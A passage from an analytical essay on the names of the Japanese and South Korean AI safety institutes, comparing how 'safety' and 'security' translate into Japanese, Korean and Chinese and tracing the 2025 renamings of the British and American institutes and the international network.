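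It found only one item for the subcategory on evaluating safety risks, a question about whether developers have a simulator if their system needs a virtual test environment. It found four items for security and resilience, mostly about defences against people who corrupt training data, copy a model or trick it with altered inputs. It found none for the subcategory on organisations encouraging a "safety-first mindset".

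The guidebook is a poor measure of how much Koreans care about AI *anjeon*. It is about trustworthiness, TTA published the edition it used before the AI Safety Institute existed, and an item on human intervention could easily count as safety under another scheme. Korea AISI lists TTA's announcement on its English news page, with a headline about "close alignment" between the two countries' frameworks for AI trustworthiness. The institute does not seem to have published its own comparison of *anjeon* and the American "safe".

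### What policy researchers inferred

Foreign researchers have mostly classified the institutes by what they do. Two think tanks, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published studies of the institutes in 2024. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, draws on both studies but gives the wrong full name for IAPS.

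In their summary, the "first wave" of institutes were government bodies that focused on safety, relied on technical expertise and generally had no regulatory powers. IAPS divided the institutes' core functions into research, standards and international cooperation. Kore and Dhawan, citing the CSIS study by Allen and Adamson, add that some countries have bodies with similar functions but different names, such as Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, listed Japan with Britain, the United States and Singapore as countries that had established AI safety institutes.

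None of these conclusions is based on the Japanese or Korean wording. Kore and Dhawan do not discuss it, and what they report from IAPS and CSIS is about functions and organisation.

Kore and Dhawan write that first-wave institutes typically have a start-up culture and give governments their own technical expertise. Parts of this description fit the Japanese institute poorly, since by its own account it was a "virtual organisation" that was slow to react. The description fits the Korean institute better.

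Reading the Japanese name would not have corrected the mistake, because *sēfuti insutityūto* suggests the British and American models even more strongly than the English does. A researcher would have learned more from the institute's official list of tasks. The South Korean name is a better guide to the institute's functions, though because of *yeonguso* rather than *anjeon*.

### Is English unusual in separating safety from security?

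The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. That week the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a short commentary, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), which claimed that English is "one of the few languages" to distinguish safety from security. It said safety is about preventing harm in general, as in aviation and nuclear power, while security often implies an adversary, as in national and airport security. Its only example from another language was Chinese, which it said uses *ānquán* for both.

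The group offered no survey of languages, but its own examples provide a simple test.

| English | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety | *kōkū anzen* 航空安全 | *hanggong anjeon* 항공안전 | *hángkōng ānquán* 航空安全 |
| Nuclear safety | *genshiryoku anzen* 原子力安全 | *wonjaryeok anjeon* 원자력안전 | *hé ānquán* 核安全 |
| Airport security check | *hoan kensa* 保安検査 | *boan geomsaek* 보안검색 | *ānjiǎn* 安检, short for *ānquán jiǎnchá* |
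| National security | *kokka anzen hoshō* 国家安全保障 | *gukga anbo* 국가안보 | *guójiā ānquán* 国家安全 |

Korean is a clear counterexample. Koreans use *anjeon* for "safety" and divide "security" between *boan* and *anbo*, a distinction that English speakers have to make with an adjective. The group could reply that *anbo* is a contraction of a phrase containing *anjeon*, but few people think about that when they use the word. A stronger reply is that *anjeon* can extend to attacks, as it does in the AI Basic Act. But English "safety" can too, and the related noun "safe" means a box that protects valuables from theft.

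Japanese gives the claim more support. It has separate words for security, such as *hoan* for checking passengers' bags and *sekyuriti* for protecting computers, but *anzen* can cover both safety and security. Japan's foreign ministry used a form of *anzen* when it translated the Seoul Statement of Intent, rendering "research security" as *kenkyū anzensei*. The English term normally means protecting research from theft and foreign interference, but the translation will suggest preventing laboratory accidents to many Japanese readers.

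The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of Japan, 2024), from the same summit, uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" in English. The Japanese version on the ministry's website translates "secure" as *anshin*, as the Hiroshima documents do.

The claim would be more accurate if limited to everyday words. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* each cover both safety and security. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but they do not correspond exactly to the English ones. The French member of the international network has *sécurité* in its name, which a translator could render as either "safety" or "security". Many languages do have one common word where English has two, though their speakers can usually make the distinction when they need to. Korean does not fit even this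 weaker claim, because it does not have one common word for both.

### The two names in Chinese

The Center for AI Policy's claim was better supported for Chinese, since every entry in the Chinese column above contains *ānquán* or an abbreviation of it. *Ānquán* is written 安全, the same two characters as *anzen* and *anjeon*. But Chinese also has *ānbǎo* (安保), used for the protection of events and airports, and *bǎo'ān* (保安), which usually means a security guard. These are the characters of Korean *anbo* and *boan*. All three languages share much of this vocabulary but use the words differently.

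A translator working into Chinese would most naturally call both institutes *réngōng zhìnéng ānquán yánjiūsuǒ* (人工智能安全研究所), "artificial intelligence safety research institute", with the name of the country in front. This is a working translation, not a quotation from a Chinese document. It matches the Korean name part for part. In the Japanese name, it replaces the two English loanwords the founders chose, *sēfuti* with 安全 and *insutityūto* with 研究所. Apart from the word for AI, the result is the name the LDP proposed in December 2023.

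Anyone translating the Chinese name back into English would have to choose between "safety" and "security", and could call either body an "AI Security Research Institute". Chinese readers also can't tell a safety institute from a security institute by name, unless the translator uses *ānbǎo* for "security" or adds the English name in brackets.

The katakana name is also harder for some readers in neighbouring countries to understand. Without knowing Japanese, a Chinese reader or a Korean who has learned Chinese characters could understand 安全研究所 but could not read セーフティ・インスティテュート, and would probably have to rely on the English name.

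## The renamings of 2025 and what Tokyo and Seoul did

Japan borrowed the English name "AI Safety Institute" from Britain and the United States, and South Korea translated it. Britain and the United States both dropped the name in 2025, and the international network did the same that December, but the Japanese and South Korean institutes kept theirs.

### Three changes in ten months

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, the first of the year's renamings. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

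Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, according to the UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute had announced the change on 8 December, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Anyone who dates the change to February 2026 has probably relied on a UK AISI post from that month, which described the network as "formerly" the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members met again in India that month, already under the new name.

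### What kind of "security"?

The British renaming changed one word in English, but a Japanese or Korean translator had to decide what the new word meant. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) listed the risks the institute would work on, including AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle added that the models themselves might be dangerous, even without a malicious user.

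No single Japanese or Korean word for "security" comfortably covers all of these dangers. The table gives the word that officials in each country would most likely use for each one.

| Danger in Kyle's statement | Closest Japanese term | Closest Korean term |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | *sekyuriti* | *boan* |
| Chemical and biological weapons | *anzen hoshō* | *anbo* |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | *chian* 治安, "public order" | *chian* 치안, "public order" |
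| Harm from the models themselves | *anzensei* | *anjeon* |

Japanese officials chose *sekyuriti*, but only when explaining the new British name. The fullest account is in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of Cabinet Office slides from about January 2026 on the government's response to the LDP's proposals for the institute. The slides left the British name in English, in Latin letters, and said that the British institute had shifted further from *anzensei* towards *sekyuriti*. Their examples of *anzensei* were the transparency, robustness and trustworthiness of AI models. Their example of *sekyuriti* was assessing whether people could use AI for crime or for cyber and chemical attacks.

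The examples in brackets were necessary because most Japanese readers would associate *sekyuriti* with hackers in a document about AI. Without them, readers might have concluded that Britain now had an institute for protecting AI systems from intruders. *Anzen hoshō* would also have misled them, by suggesting armies and treaties. It is the word for "security" in the Japanese name of the Munich conference, so it would have suited the occasion, but it would not have suited the institute's work on fraud.

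In the same slides, the Cabinet Office wrote the British institute's original name in katakana, as it had in 2024, but wrote the new name in English. It could easily have used katakana again, as *AI sekyuriti insutityūto*, and it did not explain why it didn't.

The loanwords would have shown the change from "safety" to "security" clearly, because *sēfuti* and *sekyuriti* are harder to confuse than their Sino-Japanese equivalents. If Japanese officials had called the British body an *AI anzen kenkyūjo* (AI安全研究所), as the LDP did in 2023, its new name might have been *AI anzen hoshō kenkyūjo* (AI安全保障研究所), which adds two characters and looks like an expansion of the old name. The loanword was therefore an advantage in 2025, but the founders could hardly have chosen it for that reason in 2023.

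A Korean translator has two obvious options for "AI Security Institute". *AI boan yeonguso* (AI보안연구소) suggests a computer security laboratory, while *AI anbo yeonguso* (AI안보연구소) suggests a body that advises on hostile states and weapons. *Anbo* (안보) is also the word used in the Korean name of the Munich Security Conference, and it differs by only one syllable from *anjeon* (안전), "safety". It is unclear whether Korean officials have settled on either translation. Kim Myung-joo, the Korean institute's director, discussed cyberattacks and dangerous chemicals with ZDNet Korea in November 2026 without mentioning the British institute.

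### Did the British mandate change?

Kyle told Parliament that the institute had always had these priorities, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Other parts of his department dealt with bias and discrimination. He presented the new name as a more accurate label for the same work, whereas Japan's Cabinet Office described a shift in the work. A Japanese reader would therefore think that the British institute had changed direction.

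Whichever account is right, the British mandate does not match the Japanese institute's narrow definition of *sekyuriti*. Under a literal reading of the definitions in the Japanese institute's evaluation guide, the British institute adopted the name "Security" for work that is mostly *anzensei*.

The topic Kyle excluded matters more for comparing the two institutes. If Japan had copied the new British name and Kyle's reasons for it, its institute would have had to drop or demote fairness, which is part of the institute's definition of AI *sēfuti*.

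South Korea had less reason to copy the change because the AI Basic Act's broad definition of *anjeon* already covers most of Kyle's list.

### The American change

"Center for AI Standards and Innovation" is easy to translate into Japanese and Korean, but an accurate translation gives little idea of what the centre does. "Standards" is *hyōjun* in Japanese and *pyojun* in Korean, both from the same Chinese characters. "Innovation" is usually the loanword *inobēshon* in Japanese and the Sino-Korean *hyeoksin* in Korean.

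The Cabinet Office again kept the English name, and explained that the American centre had moved from *anzensei*, or safety, to strengthening competitiveness and *kokka anzen hoshō*, or national security. It said the centre's work would include evaluating AI systems from hostile countries, looking for hidden backdoors in them, and studying how widely people had adopted foreign AI. National security is therefore part of the American mandate as the Cabinet Office describes it, although only the new British name contains the word "security".

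In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) quote Lutnick's complaint that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. They interpret the renaming as a move away from long-term risks and public accountability, towards speed and competitiveness. A Japanese reader would have expected a centre concerned with national security from the list of tasks in the Cabinet Office's slides, but not from Lutnick's remark alone.

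The word "standards" in the American institute's new name matters in practice to both Asian institutes. The Cabinet Office noted that the United States had signed memorandums with Japan and South Korea and was promoting the development of industry standards. Both institutes could keep their own names and continue cooperating with Washington.

### Old names in new documents

AISI Japan promptly recorded the British and American institutes' name changes. Its slides of 1 August 2025 include a map of the network's members that shows when each of the two changed its name and gives the new names in English.

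Japanese officials nevertheless kept using the old names. On a slide from about January 2026, the Cabinet Office listed cooperation with foreign bodies such as "the AI Safety Institutes of Britain and the United States" among the Japanese institute's duties. Neither country had an institute of that name by then, as the Cabinet Office explained on the next slide. In its annual report of March 2026, Japan AISI still compared its staff with that of the "US AISI".

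"AISI" can stand for either AI Safety Institute or AI Security Institute, so "British AISI" remained correct after February 2025. "CAISI" contains the same four letters. The LDP used AISI as a common noun in its December 2025 proposal, which called for cooperation with "the AISIs of other countries".

Japan AISI used a more careful expression for an event in Hiroshima. In *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*, it announced on 27 November 2025 that participants would discuss the work of other countries' *AI anzensei/sekyuriti* bodies, or "AI safety and security agencies" in the English version. This wording covers the British institute under its new name and those that kept "Safety". It also uses *anzensei*, the ordinary Japanese word for safety, instead of the *sēfuti* in the institute's own name.

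### A network that no longer names its members

The network's new name posed a different problem for translators. Its words are simple, but they no longer indicate what sort of organisation belongs to the network. A Japanese version might be *senshin AI no keisoku, hyōka, kagaku no tame no kokusai nettowāku*, "international network for advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

In its 2026 annual report, Japan AISI gave the new English name as "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation Science", leaving out the "and" between "Evaluation" and "Science" and so making two subjects read as one. It did not translate the name into Japanese, and in the same paragraph and elsewhere in the report it called the group *AISI kokusai nettowāku*, the "AISI International Network".

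The institute usually called the group this before the change and was still doing so in July 2026. It offered no explanation. The old name does fairly describe a network to which several AISIs belong. Japan AISI's list of international news, *活動(International)*, has an entry for the network's mission statement in 2024 but none for the new name. The annual report covers the change in one clause and mentions that Japan presented its evaluation tools at the San Diego meeting.

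The Korean institute's director said more, telling MLex, a regulatory news service, that the main purpose of the renaming was to realign the network's priorities with the rapid changes in AI over the year since its launch (Choonsik Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). MLex also reported that the change followed British-led calls to stop using the old name. The director's explanation is close to the British government's, which referred to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but neither explains why the network dropped the word "safety" in particular.

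In the same interview, the director said his agency was preparing a "national AI safety ecosystem master plan" before the AI Basic Act took effect in early 2026. South Korea had thus accepted a network name without "safety" while planning a national policy with the word in its title. These decisions are compatible because the network focuses on measuring and evaluating AI, while the Korean institute has a wider legal mandate.

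The network met in Seoul during the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI shortened the network's new name to NAAIMES and listed Japan and South Korea among the members. It also credited articles to the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, so Singapore and Canada had kept "safety" in their institutes' names too. The paper translated the *sécurité* in the French institute's name as "Security".

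### Two sets of Japanese slides

The Japanese institute regularly updates its introductory slides about itself. The August 2025 and July 2026 versions differ in several ways relevant to its name.

| | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events leading to the institute's foundation | The Hiroshima AI Process and the AI Safety Summit | The Hiroshima AI Process |
| Link to the summit's web page | Yes | Yes |
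| British and American renamings | Both noted, with dates | Not mentioned |
| Name for the network | *AISI kokusai nettowāku* | *AISI kokusai nettowāku* |
| Britain's role in the network | Secretariat | Coordinator |
| Third of the institute's three roles | Working with research bodies | Leading international coordination |
| Number of slides | 28 | 18 |

AISI Japan removed both the British summit and the implication that other countries had acted first from its sentence on the institute's origins. In August 2025 it wrote that an institute had been founded *Nihon de mo*, "in Japan too". In July 2026 it wrote *Nihon ni okeru*, "in Japan", and presented the institute as the product of a process that Japan itself had started.

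The summit had already become less prominent. In the version of 1 May 2025, Japan AISI gave it a separate box on the timeline, between Kishida's proposal of the Hiroshima process and the announcement of the institute. By August the box was gone, although the sentence still mentioned the summit. Japan AISI's English slides of the same date also credited "the UK-hosted AI Safety Summit". The link that was still there in July 2026 looks like a remnant of the older versions.

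The institute did not give a reason for these edits. The Cabinet Office stated twice in its slides of about January 2026 that the 2023 summit had prompted the founding of the institutes, so the edits do not amount to a government decision to stop crediting Britain. The timing also makes a reaction to the British renaming unlikely, because the August 2025 version mentioned both the summit and the renaming. The renamings may have disappeared simply because they were on the map of members, which the shorter version does not have.

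### More security under the same name

Within a year of the British change, Japan's government decided to give its institute more security work. On 19 December 2025 Takaichi told ministers to strengthen it drastically, aiming for 200 people, as in Britain. Her instruction contained three words for safety and security: she referred to growing anxiety about the *anzensei* of AI, asked ministers to do everything possible to ensure AI *sekyuriti*, and used the institute's name, which includes *sēfuti*.

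The Cabinet Office acknowledged that the institute did not check AI systems for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions, or attempts to influence people's thinking from the standpoint of national security or cybersecurity. The government planned to use a supplementary budget of 8.8 billion yen, up from 380 million yen in the previous year's supplementary budget, to enable the institute to evaluate AI "not only for *sēfuti* [safety] but also for *sekyuriti* [security]."

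That phrase conflicts with the institute's definition, which includes *sekyuriti* in AI *sēfuti*. The Cabinet Office treated the two as separate subjects, and the British government's change of name suggests the same distinction. The institute's name still fits its new work under the institute's definition, but describes only half of that work under the Cabinet Office's usage.

There is no sign that officials used this to argue for a new name. The LDP made five requests in December 2025. It wanted the institute to grow to 60 people as a first step, every ministry to send staff, and the institute to be free to pay more than civil service salaries. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share supervision of the institute, and Japan to host an AI summit soon. The Cabinet Office's plans for carrying out these requests included preparing a change in the law on supervision, but nothing about the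 name.

No one in the Japanese government publicly defended keeping the name, either. The Cabinet Office simply listed the current names, AIセーフティ・インスティテュート in Japanese and "Japan AI Safety Institute", or J-AISI, in English. The institute used the same katakana name in *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, its report to the ministries in early 2026.

### The names in December 2026

Both institutes still had their original names in early December 2026. The Japanese institute used AIセーフティ・インスティテュート in its slides and evaluation guide that July, and nothing suggests a change since then. The Korean institute was still called AI안전연구소 in Kim's interview on 19 November. It had also kept its English name, which MLex used in *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026), about the agreement the institute signed with OpenAI in June on evaluating AI in high-risk sectors.

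The Korean name would probably be harder to change, because it appears in the heading of Article 12 of the AI Basic Act. Legislators amended the Act in January 2026, after all three foreign name changes, but left *anjeon* in the heading. Neither government appears to have proposed a new name for its institute.
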